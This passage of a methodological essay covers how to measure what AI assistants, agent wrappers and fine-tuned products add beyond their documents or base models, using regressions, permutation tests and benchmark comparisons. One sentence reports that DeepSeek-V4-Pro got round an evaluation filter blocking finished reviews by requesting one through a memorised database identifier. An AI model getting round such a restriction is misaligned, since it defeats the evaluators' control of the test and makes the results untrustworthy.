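|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor the assistant's model | 50% | 50% |
| Documents with the fixed reader | 80% | 80% |
| Assistant's model alone | 75% | 65% |
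| Assistant's model with documents | 90% | 80% |
| What documents add to the model | 15 points | 15 points |
| What the model adds to documents | 10 points | 0 points |

Without the files, the first assistant's model can answer 500 questions from its training and guesses on the rest. With the files, it can answer 800 without guessing: the 700 that a careful person could answer from the files, plus 100 from its training. Of the 10 points it adds to the fixed reader's accuracy, 5 therefore come from better reading and 5 from outside knowledge. The second assistant's model can answer 300 questions from its training, but the fixed reader finds all of those answers in the files, and the model finds none that the reader misses.

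Zhang and colleagues define the utility of a passage for a model as

utility = accuracy with the passage − accuracy without it

Applying this measure to all the retrieved passages together gives both assistants 15 points, although only the first adds anything to the documents. The original definition applies to one passage at a time, so two documents that answer a question only when combined would each have a utility of zero.

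Their results show how much utility depends on what the model already knows. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the same 20 retrieved passages raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 22 points, from 36.2% to 58.1%, and Qwen3-8B's by 34 points, from 24.7% to 58.4%. The two models were about equally accurate with the passages, so the gains differed mainly because Qwen3-8B was less accurate without them. The experiment has no fixed reader, so it can't show whether either model added anything to the passages.

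Zhang and colleagues also selected the passages that had each led the model to a correct answer. With these, Llama's accuracy rose to 80.3%, compared with 70.5% with passages human annotators chose. This is a useful upper limit on what better retrieval could achieve. But selecting passages this way requires the correct answers, so a reference built from these passages would contain leaked outcomes.

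How well a model answers from memory is also a poor predictor of how well it answers when given a source. *ListQA* (2026) asked models for lists of facts, with and without the web page that contained the answers. Gemma 4 31B did worse than GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without the page and better than both with it.

Two of the cells need checking. For the cell with neither the documents nor the assistant's model, the fixed reader can answer without documents, and it should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the questions give away some answers or the reader remembers them. In the model-alone cell, the model may have seen the documents during training, which would make retrieval seem to add less even though the knowledge came from the same documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training a model further on synthetic text made from a small collection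 gave more than 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave. Using documents published after the model's training cutoff reduces this problem.

### Turning answers into probabilities

Accuracy can understate what an assistant adds. The fixed reader gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on the 400 questions it can't settle. The first assistant settles half of these and guesses the rest, so 75% of its answers to them are right. A user who sees only "yes" or "no" gains an average of 0.131 nats on these questions, or 0.052 nats across all 1,000. If the assistant also marks which answers are guesses, the average gain across all 1,000 rises to 0.139 nats, although its accuracy is still 90%.

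For yes-or-no questions, the analyst can ask both systems for a probability of "yes" and run the encompassing regression described earlier, with the fixed reader as the source. Open-ended questions are harder because the two systems may give different answers. The probability that the reader's answer is right and the probability that the assistant's is right then refer to different events. One solution is to compare probabilities for the same list of answers:

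1. Run each system many times on each question. List every answer that either system gives, plus "something else".
2. Record how often each system gives each answer. Use earlier graded questions to convert these shares into probabilities of being correct, since a system can repeat the same mistake every time. Give every answer at least a small probability, such as 0.01.
3. Let gₐ be the reader's probability for answer a and fₐ the assistant's. Fit a model in which the probability of a is proportional to gₐ^β × fₐ^γ, once with γ fixed at zero and once with γ free.
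4. Calculate the assistant's log-likelihood gain on new questions.

Detecting a gain of 0.052 nats would take about 75 independent questions, according to the formula in the section on errors, or more if several questions concern the same document.

The grading can also favour the model. Analysts often have a language model mark open-ended answers, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines what happens when the correct answer supplied to the grader conflicts with the one it would have given itself. If the grader shares the assistant's errors, it may mark them as correct and inflate the scores in both cells that contain the assistant's model. A person should therefore check some of the grades, especially where the assistant and the fixed reader disagree.

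### Swapping answers between matched cases

The permutation test that Alur and colleagues applied to emergency-room physicians, which swaps predictions within pairs of nearly identical cases, needs no regression.

Their data covered 3,617 patients, and the standard risk score used nine facts about each. They could form 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine. In most pairs, swapping the physicians' decisions changed nothing, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. But a swap would have increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in only 2. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the two counts would have been about equal. With only the 100 closest pairs, the counts were 5 and 1, and the difference was not quite statistically significant.

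Physicians made the correct decision for 55% of patients. Admitting only patients with a risk score above 7 would have been correct for 79%, but it would have meant sending home 27% of the patients who needed care. The physicians sent home about 1% of those patients.

To adapt the test to an assistant, the analyst can pair the 400 questions that the fixed reader can't settle and swap the assistant's answers within each pair. For the first assistant, swapping would increase errors in about 56 of the 200 pairs and reduce them in about 6. For an assistant that only guessed on these questions, we would expect 25 pairs of each kind.

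The difficult part is deciding when two texts are nearly identical. They need to support "yes" equally strongly, and an assistant with no outside knowledge should be equally likely to answer "yes" to both. Similar wording isn't enough. If the deadline is May 15, receipts dated May 3 and June 3 differ by one word but support opposite answers. An assistant that only copied the documents would make more errors if those answers were swapped, so it would pass the test without adding any information.

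It would be better to match cases on the type of question, the fixed reader's probability and the facts that bear on the answer, such as the number of days between deadline and delivery. Suppliers' names can differ between the two cases, because a name may allow the model to recall something from its training. As a check, the analyst can run the test on a second reader that uses only the documents. If that reader passes, the texts in each pair probably still differ in ways that matter. Matching on the fixed reader's probability alone is easier, but then the test also counts better reading as added information.

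Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't scale well to inputs with many dimensions, and text is an extreme case. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah replace the pairs with the groups described earlier, in which no algorithm from a chosen class can tell the inputs apart. They tried this on 500 chest X-rays and eight leading algorithms. All eight diagnosed a collapsed lung in the same 148 patients. Among those patients, one radiologist correctly cleared 43% of those without the condition and identified 84% of those with it. If the radiologist had cleared patients at random, these two figures would have added up to about 100%.

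The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they contributed by reading the same source better. The result may overstate their contribution, because the correct diagnosis was the majority opinion of five other radiologists, who may make similar mistakes. The method also works on free text once a model has converted it into a probability, so it can be used to test assistants. An analyst could build several predictors that use only the documents, group the questions that none of them can distinguish, and check whether the assistant's answers still predict the outcome within each group.

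### Faithfulness answers a different question

Many evaluations of assistants report faithfulness, the share of statements that the documents support. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) measures faithfulness for the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Xu and colleagues collected summaries in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 claims, and had a language model compare each claim with the pages the summary cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, disagreed with one another about 1.4%, and did not mention 7.0%.

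A claim in that last group could be true information missing from the sources, or it could be invented. For example, one summary stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of the cited pages mentioned. If that was true, the summary added information. Someone has to check the claim itself to find out, because a faithfulness score only compares it with the sources. For the same reason, a summary that accurately repeats a false claim from its source still counts as perfectly faithful.

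Ranking products by faithfulness can therefore put them in the wrong order for added information. Suppose both supplier assistants decline to answer instead of guessing. The first answers 800 questions, and the files support 700 of the answers, so its faithfulness is 87.5%. The second answers 600, and the files support all of them, so its faithfulness is 100%. But the second adds nothing beyond the fixed reader, while the first assistant's 100 unsupported answers are all correct. Those 100 are harder for a user to verify, which is a good reason to care about faithfulness but a separate concern from added information.

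In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google and graded the AI summaries against criteria written by physicians (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements with citations (95% interval 45% to 69%). This is far below the 89% for Google's summaries in the spring, but the questions and checking methods differed. The correlation between a summary's faithfulness and its score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01. Summaries with no citations scored 40.4%, against 39.2% for those with citations.

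These results could mean that the answers came mostly from the model's training, but there are other explanations. Google's summaries lacked citations more often on long and high-risk questions, so the summaries with and without citations answered different kinds of question. The classifier that judged support agreed with human coders only 81% of the time, and its errors would weaken any true correlation. Agnoli and colleagues note that settling the matter would require comparing Gemini, the model behind the summaries, with and without retrieved documents. Their study lacks the model-alone cell of the four-cell design.

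### When the model and the documents disagree

An assistant that always follows its documents repeats their errors. One that always trusts its training ignores their corrections. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a model as choosing the answer with the highest value of

λ × score without documents + (1 − λ) × score with documents

where λ is the weight on what the model learned in training. λ can vary from question to question, and ideally it would be high only when the model's memory is more reliable than the documents. According to the paper, the way models combine the two depends on how coherent the result is, and not on which is true.

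Misleading documents can make a model fail many questions it would answer correctly without them. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 7B on questions it had answered correctly without documents. On three sets of questions with wrong or mixed documents, its accuracy fell to 32%, 20% and 29%. After training to resist wrong documents, its accuracy was 90%, 80% and 66%. Because the researchers selected questions the model had got right, its accuracy might have slipped a little on a second attempt even without the documents, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

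To find such conflicts, an analyst has to record the model's answer before the model sees any documents. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) asks each question twice, once open-ended and once as multiple choice, and treats agreement between the answers as a sign of confidence. It then supplies evidence that contradicts the answer. For tasks in which the model uses tools, it selects questions on which the model is confidently wrong, and a comparison set on which the model is confidently right or has no strong belief. The comparison set is necessary because a model that defers to every document would do well on questions where the model is wrong and the document is right.

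Models seem least likely to follow documents when the documents would be most useful. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents most often failed to change a model's answer when the fact was disputed or changes over time. An up-to-date document is especially likely to contain something the model lacks when the fact changes over time.

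On other questions, documents often add little. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) found that relevant documents often left a model's internal representations largely unchanged and mainly reinforced information the model already contained. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, even passages chosen by human annotators sometimes made models slightly less accurate on questions they could already answer.

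### Relaying research and news

An assistant that reaches a correct medical conclusion may have combined dozens of studies or repeated a finished review it found. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) distinguished these cases by blocking the finished review in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* They gave agents more than 9,000 questions based on Cochrane reviews and compared the facts in the agents' answers with the reviewers' conclusions. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, is high only if an answer is both correct and complete.

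Blocking the reviews lowered every system's score, by 0.020 to 0.172, and the best score without them was 0.337. Some of the systems' unrestricted performance therefore came from relaying experts' existing conclusions. The share is uncertain because the filter also removed some legitimate pages and initially missed a few leaks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro bypassed the filter by using a memorised identifier to request a review from a database. The researchers then blocked this method.

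Consumer products did poorly even at relaying sources. Google's AI summaries, the medical assistant OpenEvidence and similar products scored between 0.361 and 0.522, although they had access to the finished reviews. A link to the right review would have given users a more complete answer, at least by this measure.

News assistants also make many errors when relaying their sources. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers; 31% had significant problems with sourcing, the most common kind, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy. In one answer, Gemini treated a satirical Radio France segment as factual reporting. Among the answers the BBC judged, 37% had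 significant problems, down from 51% in a similar study it had run earlier.

Of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 47% had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. This fits the finding that models tend not to follow documents about facts that change over time, but the assistants may instead have retrieved old articles.

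The broadcasters did not compare the assistants with an ordinary search, so their study can't show whether users would have been better informed without them. A test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, did include search engines. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. AI summaries above search results did less well.

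Assistants may not use a correction even after it is published. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles about those claims, and got misinformation both times. The chatbots may have failed to find the articles, or found them but answered from training. Asking the same questions with the article in the prompt would show which happened.

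## Testing agent wrappers and fine-tuned products against their base models

An analyst can test an agent wrapper or a fine-tuned product by giving it and its base model the same tasks. But the base model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and its success rate depends on its settings, its tools and how much computation it gets. In most unfair comparisons, the base model had poor settings, too few tools or too little computation.

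### What the bare model should be given

The analyst should run the product and the bare model in the same period, with the same model version in both. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some providers change a model's weights without notice while keeping its name. Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model thinks before answering, also has to match. In their tests, raising it left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 cases.

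The bare model also needs the product's tools and documents. A simple way to provide the tools is ReAct, a loop in which the model takes an action, reads the result and acts again.

The last requirement is that the wrapper and the base model use equal amounts of computation. If a wrapper calls the model 20 times per task, the base model should also answer 20 times, with the majority answer taken as its final answer. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argued for controlling costs, but publications often don't report them. The survey of forecasting agents by Xu and colleagues cites an audit in which none of eight papers on agents reported running costs.

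Budgets can rarely be equal in every respect, because tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), money, time and number of answers don't rise together. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for unequal budgets. A product gets credit for a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource. A gain is ruled out if a baseline that used no more than the product did at least as well.

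An analyst can separate the sources of a gain by adding them one at a time. The percentages here are invented:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Bare model, one answer | 50% |
| Bare model, majority of 20 answers | 56% |
| Bare model with the product's tools in a simple loop, same budget | 68% |
| Product | 71% |

A vendor could advertise a gain of 21 points. Extra computation accounts for 6 of them, the tools for 12, and the vendor's instructions and control logic for 3. The split depends somewhat on the order in which these are added, since extra computation may help more once the model has tools. For a buyer who already has the tools, the product adds 3 points.

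### Counting task by task

Suppose a product judges whether reported software bugs are real security flaws. An analyst gives it 200 reports, half of them real, and also runs the product's base model many times on each. On 100 reports, the base model gives the same answer every time, and 80 of those answers are correct. On the other 100, its answers split evenly, so a single run is right half the time. One run of the base model therefore gets 65% right on average, and taking the majority answer across runs doesn't improve on that.

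The product, called the checker, gets 70% of each kind of report right, whether or not the bare model is right. A second product is the bare model under a new name. The table compares one run of each product with one run of the bare model.

| | Checker | Renamed model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 91 | 105 |
| Only the base model right | 39 | 25 |
| Only the product right | 49 | 25 |
| Neither right | 21 | 45 |

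McNemar's test for equal accuracy, published in 1947, uses only the tasks on which one system succeeds and the other fails. If b is the number only the base model gets right and c the number only the product gets right, the statistic is

(c − b)² / (b + c)

When the two are equally accurate, the test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the 5% threshold is 3.84. The checker's statistic is 10²/88 = 1.14, which is not significant. An analyst would need about 1,400 reports for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The renamed model's statistic is zero. If b + c is small, an exact binomial test is safer than the approximation.

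The test needs one result per task from each system. An analyst who runs each system five times on 200 tasks still has only 200 independent tasks, so they should average the runs within each task before comparing the systems.

### Testing for added information

McNemar's test has the same limitation as the test of equal accuracy for forecasts, and the remedy is again an encompassing regression. The outcome is whether the bug is real, and the source's forecast is the share of bare-model runs that answered "yes":

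log-odds of a real flaw = α + β × log-odds(s) + γ × m

Here s is the share of "yes" answers, moved slightly away from 0 and 1 to keep its log-odds finite. The variable m is 1 if the product answers "yes" and −1 if it answers "no". The coefficient β corrects for the model's overconfidence, because its unanimous answers are right only 80% of the time.

For the checker, γ is 0.85 and the log-likelihood gain is 0.068 nats per report. With N = 200 reports, 2N times the gain is 27, far above the threshold of 3.84. About 60 reports would have given an 80% chance of detecting the gain. For the renamed model, the gain is zero.

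The bare model's share has to come from many runs. With only one, the renamed model would seem to add 0.016 nats, because two runs that agree are more likely to be right than one run alone. With ten, all the runs will agree on only one in 512 of the reports where the model is evenly split. The analyst can check the method by treating one extra run of the bare model as a product and confirming that its gain is close to zero.

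For tasks with no yes-or-no answer to predict, such as writing a program, an analyst can regress the product's success on the base model's success rate for each task. A wrapper that runs the model once in the ordinary way should succeed at the same rate as the model on each task, so it should never solve tasks the model never solves. If a product regularly solves such tasks, that is strong evidence that it contributes something new.

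But a user who doesn't know which solutions are correct can't calculate a success rate, so this regression doesn't show what a user could learn from the product. To measure that, the analyst can list every candidate solution and use a regression to predict whether each one works from two facts the user can see: the share of bare-model runs that produced an equivalent solution, and whether the product produced it. Two programs could count as equivalent if they give the same outputs on a set of trial inputs.

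Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted a larger regression of this kind to 30,859 agent runs, many of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It has separate effects for the task, the model, the scaffold (the software around the model) and their interactions. They found that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks a model solves without raising its total score, so comparing only total scores would miss the difference.

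They also measured how closely the rankings of the same models agreed under two scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks, where 1 means the same order. A wrapper that helps one model may therefore do little for another, and testing it on more tasks with the same model won't show whether it does.

### Why "solved by either" overstates the benefit

At least one of the checker and the base model is right on 179 of the 200 reports, or 89.5%. Customers who use both can't count on reaching that figure, because they don't know which to trust when the two disagree. The best available rule, following the base model when its runs agree and the checker when they split, gets 75% right.

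With the renamed model, at least one of the two runs is right on 77.5% of the reports, but a user who has both is still right only 65% of the time. With five runs of the bare model, at least one is right on 88% of the reports.

*ReCreate* (2026) ran one model in five scaffolds on a set of software issues. Of these issues, 184 were solved by at least one scaffold, 147 by the best scaffold, and 52 by all five. The paper treats the 37 issues that only the other scaffolds solved as room for improvement through better scaffolds. Some of that gap is probably luck, because the best scaffold would likely solve a few of the 37 if it were run again.

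"Solved by either" is the right figure when a reliable check exists. If a complete set of tests shows whether a program works, the user can run both systems and keep whichever program passes. The comparison must then let the bare model use the same tests to choose among its own attempts.

### More agents or more samples

Some wrappers have several copies of a model discuss a task. *PACE* re-examines a study that covers 14 pairings of model and benchmark. On average, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five copies 71.5%, and a simple vote among the five copies' answers from before the debate 74.7%. By the paper's formula, a debate of this size uses as many tokens as 10 to 30 separate answers, so the vote was more accurate and used far fewer tokens.

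Across the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, multi-agent systems beat a single run in 123 comparisons that also had a repeated-sampling baseline. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared against that baseline, though most of those 53 advantages had been small enough to be noise. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't show how often multi-agent systems help in general.

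*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with multi-agent systems on questions that require several facts, giving each the same limit on thinking tokens. The results were similar. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% and the best of five multi-agent designs averaged 38.0%. The single agent did worse only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. However, the limits didn't constrain both kinds of system equally when they used Google's Gemini models. A single agent's visible reasoning stopped well short of its budget, while the multi-agent systems produced more visible reasoning.

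Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data-processing inequality, since the messages agents exchange come only from the context they were given. Dividing the work among agents could still help in practice if a model uses a long context badly.

Agents can give one another new information if they start with different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by splitting the evidence for each question among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, so that each copy's shared evidence favoured a wrong answer. The copies answered 18.2% of questions correctly when they debated, and 1.0% when they voted using nearly the same number of tokens. But they did better, at 24.8%, when they received messages about unrelated questions, so the content of the debate doesn't explain its advantage over voting. One copy with all the evidence answered 92.5% correctly, using about a thirtieth of the debate's tokens.

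### One model in several scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on a benchmark of research tasks for general assistants. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Those scores exclude runs affected by a software fault. When those runs were counted as failures, the largest gap between scaffolds was 14 points.

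The 28 points also don't isolate the effect of the scaffold's design, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Those two had identical tools, so the comparison between them is cleaner. On the harder tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% with the scaffold that writes a plan and then carries it out, and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater. The confidence intervals overlap, but the simpler scaffold also cost less, at $0.23 per correct answer against $0.41. On the easier tasks, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% with the plan-first scaffold, clearly its worst result.

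More computation probably doesn't explain the gains over ReAct. On the harder tasks, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, while the other two averaged 9 and 6, and ReAct also wrote the most text.

Instructions and tools designed for a particular job seem to help. Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds built for one benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold on the same models. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research from its code and data, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software issues. Budgets were not equal, however, and the general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

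One of those results did not hold for a later model. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the leaderboard's team reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the specialised scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The older Opus 4.1 had scored almost 10 points higher in the specialised scaffold than in Claude Code. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the newer model to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions written for weaker models may have reduced its performance in the specialised scaffold. Correcting the grading and removing an impossible task then raised the score from 78% to 95%, so comparing 95% with the original 42% would exaggerate what Claude Code contributed.

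On other tasks, Claude Code gave the same model no clear advantage. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, estimated the length of tasks each system could complete, measured in human working time. METR resampled the tasks many times to gauge uncertainty. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's own scaffold in only 14.5%. Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

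The two findings come from different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. The baselines also differ. METR compared Claude Code with a bare loop, while the leaderboard team compared it with a scaffold that may have hindered the model.

Test questions can also leak through the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues found that an official scaffold for a customer-service benchmark included test questions among its worked examples, and they excluded that scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used the same scaffold on a different part of the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 by three tasks in that scaffold and by one task in each of three others. The known leak is in the airline questions and these were retail questions, so the leak may not explain the difference.

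### What forecasting bots gain from their design

Metaculus runs tournaments for AI forecasters and enters its own simple bots. The bots all use the same prompt of about 30 lines, search for news, forecast five times and submit a combined answer. They are a good baseline because they already include search and repeated sampling.

Early on, few competitors could beat simple bots. According to Metaculus' *Q1 AI benchmarking results*, the best bot in the first quarter of 2025 ran OpenAI's o1 with a single prompt, and the choice of model mattered more than the design around it. By spring 2026, the best simple bot ranked only 18th of 173, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*.

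Metaculus scores bots against the other entrants on each question, with zero as the average. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the top five bots with more elaborate designs in fall 2025 beat their simple counterpart by 5 to 11 points per question, which is about the gain from nine months of progress in the underlying models. But these were the five best of many entrants, so some of their lead was probably luck.

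Much of the lead could also come from computation. Prize winners in that tournament averaged about 28 model calls per question, against 7 for the others. In the spring tournament, raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort was enough to increase a simple bot's score from 4.6 to 11.3, and higher effort improved all eight models Metaculus tried it on. The scores come from different groups of entrants, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the increase is about as large as the advantage of an elaborate design.

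There is less evidence that better instructions help. Metaculus optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 by rewarding forecasts close to the human crowd's, a method poorly suited to finding information the crowd lacks. The new prompt beat the old one by that measure but did worse in live forecasting, scoring 2.8 points per question against the old prompt's 4.7.

Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compared 33 features of bots in the spring 2026 tournament with their scores. No feature correlated significantly with score after correction for the number of tests. The strongest correlation, 0.42, was with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast. Only about 40 bots had enough forecasts to include, so the analysis could easily have missed useful features. A survey also can't establish what caused a score. Varying one feature at a time in the simple bots would be more informative.

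The language model may contribute nothing to numerical forecasts. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which several forecasting systems were as accurate, or more accurate, after it was removed.

### Medical models and their base models

In medicine, researchers can test many specialised models against the general models they came from. The specialised models usually win, but by varying amounts. *Medmarks* (2026) tested six recent medical models and found gains over their base models on most of its datasets. In one pair that wasn't properly matched, Baichuan-M2 won 55.2% of its comparisons and its base model won 50.0%. Baichuan-M2 reasons at length before answering and the base model doesn't, so the difference may have little to do with medical training.

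Larger models seem to benefit less from fine-tuning. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 with MedGemma, its medical version, on diagnosis from text and images. With 4 billion parameters, MedGemma was more accurate in most specialties, by 0.24 on kidney disease and 0.10 on neurology. With 27 billion, it had no advantage in those two but kept one in some other specialties. The larger general model may already have learned much of what the medical training covered.

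Specialised training can also make a model worse. *MMBU* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical images, includes six pairs of specialised and general models. In one pair, the medical model Lingshu-32B scored below its general counterpart in most domains. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes earlier research as inconsistent. Further training has harmed some models, especially when the new text differed greatly from their earlier training data. Studies in law and finance had more success by merging the specialised model's weights with the general model's.

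A buyer should compare a product with the best current general model as well as with its own base model, because a product can beat its base model and still not be the best choice. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), two medical models scored about 17% and 20% higher than their base models, in relative terms, but Qwen3-8B, a newer general model with no medical training, had the highest average score.

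The same applies to a legal or financial product that has its own database. Comparing it with a general model that can't read the database shows what the whole product offers. To find out whether the specialised training contributes anything, the analyst has to give the general model access to the database too.

### New knowledge or better presentation

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by teaching it facts. It can also raise the score by teaching the model to answer in the expected format, write in a style that graders like, or state more realistic probabilities. These can all be useful, but a buyer could often get the last three with a better prompt or a simple correction.

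*MedMeta* (2026) compared Gemma with MedGemma, its medically fine-tuned version, on writing the conclusions of medical reviews, first from memory and then with the underlying studies supplied. MedGemma's conclusions were rated significantly higher when written from memory, but there was no significant difference when the models had the studies. The medical training therefore seems to have given MedGemma knowledge that the studies also contain, so it would add little for a user who already has them. Language models rated the conclusions written from memory and may have preferred MedGemma's style, so its advantage there may not come entirely from knowledge.

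To check whether an advantage over the base model comes from style and format, an analyst can show the base model a few examples of the expected answer and have graders judge only the facts, without knowing which system wrote each answer. If the advantage disappears, it probably came from presentation.

Forecasts allow a more exact check. Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting models, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B and tested both versions on 251 open Polymarket questions in the summer of 2025. Fine-tuning improved the Brier score from 0.253 to 0.199, while the market scored 0.170. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 19.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

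Those figures imply that recalibration alone could have achieved at least two-thirds of the 0.054 improvement. Correcting an average gap of 0.192 improves the Brier score on the same questions by at least 0.192², or 0.037, which would have brought the base model to 0.216 or better. The correction would work less well on new questions, because some of the gap measured on only 251 questions is due to chance.

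The remaining third may reflect a better ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Lightning Rod Labs could test this by recalibrating both models on earlier questions and then measuring the fine-tuned model's log-likelihood gain over the base model on later ones.

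## Whether added information helps the people who use it

Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30% gains nothing from the information a product adds by correctly raising a forecast from 60% to 80%, because they would have taken the umbrella anyway. A product can also help without adding any information, for example when the user had no time to read its source.

### One forecast, four users

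The value of an intermediary for a decision is

expected payoff with the source and the intermediary − expected payoff with the source alone

where the user takes the best available action in each case.

Suppose the events in the running example are late deliveries. A late delivery costs the user $100, unless they have already paid for a backup. The market gives every delivery a 0.7 chance of being late. The recalibrated B correctly gives half of them a chance of 1.0 and the other half 0.4. A backup is worth buying if the chance of a late delivery is greater than the backup's price divided by $100. The table shows the average cost per delivery for four users whose backups have different prices.

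| Cost of a backup | Expense with the market price alone | Expense with the price and B | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| $60 | $60 | $50 | $10 |
| $70 | $70 | $55 | $15 |
| $90 | $70 | $65 | $5 |

B adds 0.274 nats of information for all four users. The first user buys a backup whether the probability is 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0, so B doesn't change that decision. The third user gains the most, because that user was undecided at the market price.

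An intermediary that adds no information has no value to users who already make the best use of the source. If it does add information, it has positive value at some decision threshold, but perhaps not at one that any of its customers uses.

These values also assume that users interpret the forecasts correctly. If the user with the $60 backup takes B's raw forecasts of 0.5 and 0.1 at face value, they never buy a backup and spend $70 per delivery, $10 more than with the market price. US policymakers may have made a similar mistake when they based interest rates partly on inflation forecasts that added no information to their staff's forecasts.

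### What a better score means for users

If the loss is 1 and users' backup costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Brier score is exactly twice the average amount that users lose for lack of perfect foresight. Suppose the forecast is p. If the event doesn't happen, every user with a cost below p has paid for a backup that wasn't needed, and the average waste across all users is p²/2. If the event does happen, every user with a cost c above p loses 1 instead of paying c, and the average excess loss across all users is (1 − p)²/2.

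Recalibrated B's score is 0.09 better than the market's, so it saves these users an average of 0.045, or $4.50 per delivery when the loss is $100. The log score weights each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. Much of a product's log-likelihood gain could therefore come from helping people who act on very small risks.

A better score therefore means a better average result for a particular mix of users. It doesn't guarantee a better result for each of them. That would require a kind of dominance that Feng and colleagues rarely found between language models. A buyer who knows their costs can go through past questions, work out what they would have done with and without the product, and compare the payoffs.

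### Radiologists under three sets of rewards

The same distinction matters when people review a model's decisions. Audits such as the permutation test for expertise check whether a reviewer knows something the model doesn't. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue that a hospital that has to ration its reviewers' time needs to know instead whether that knowledge would change what the hospital does.

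Their measure, boundary regret, compares the action that is best according to the model alone with the action that is best after the probabilities are updated with the reviewer's opinion. It is the expected payoff of the second action minus that of the first, both calculated with the updated probabilities. For the user with the $60 backup, the regret from buying is $20 if B forecasts 0.4 and $0 if B forecasts 1.0, because buying is then still the best action. The average is $10, which is B's value in the table.

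Shah and colleagues prove that average boundary regret always equals the value of the information, and they checked the proof with the proof checker Lean. The updated probabilities average to the original ones, so keeping the original action has the same expected payoff with or without the reviewer, and any gain has to come from switching to a different action. The equality is a form of a classical result, which they turn into a score for each case and reviewer.

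In one simulation, a safe action was best whatever the reviewer said, so the reviewer had no decision value in any case. It still improved the log score by 0.595 nats, more than the 0.408 nats in a simulation where reviewers did change decisions.

They then applied the measure to five radiologists and a chest X-ray model, using 500 images and five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. For each radiologist, they took the majority opinion of the other four as the correct diagnosis. On average, a radiologist added 0.387 nats of information to the model. Shah and colleagues kept the model, radiologists and images the same and changed only the rewards for correct decisions.

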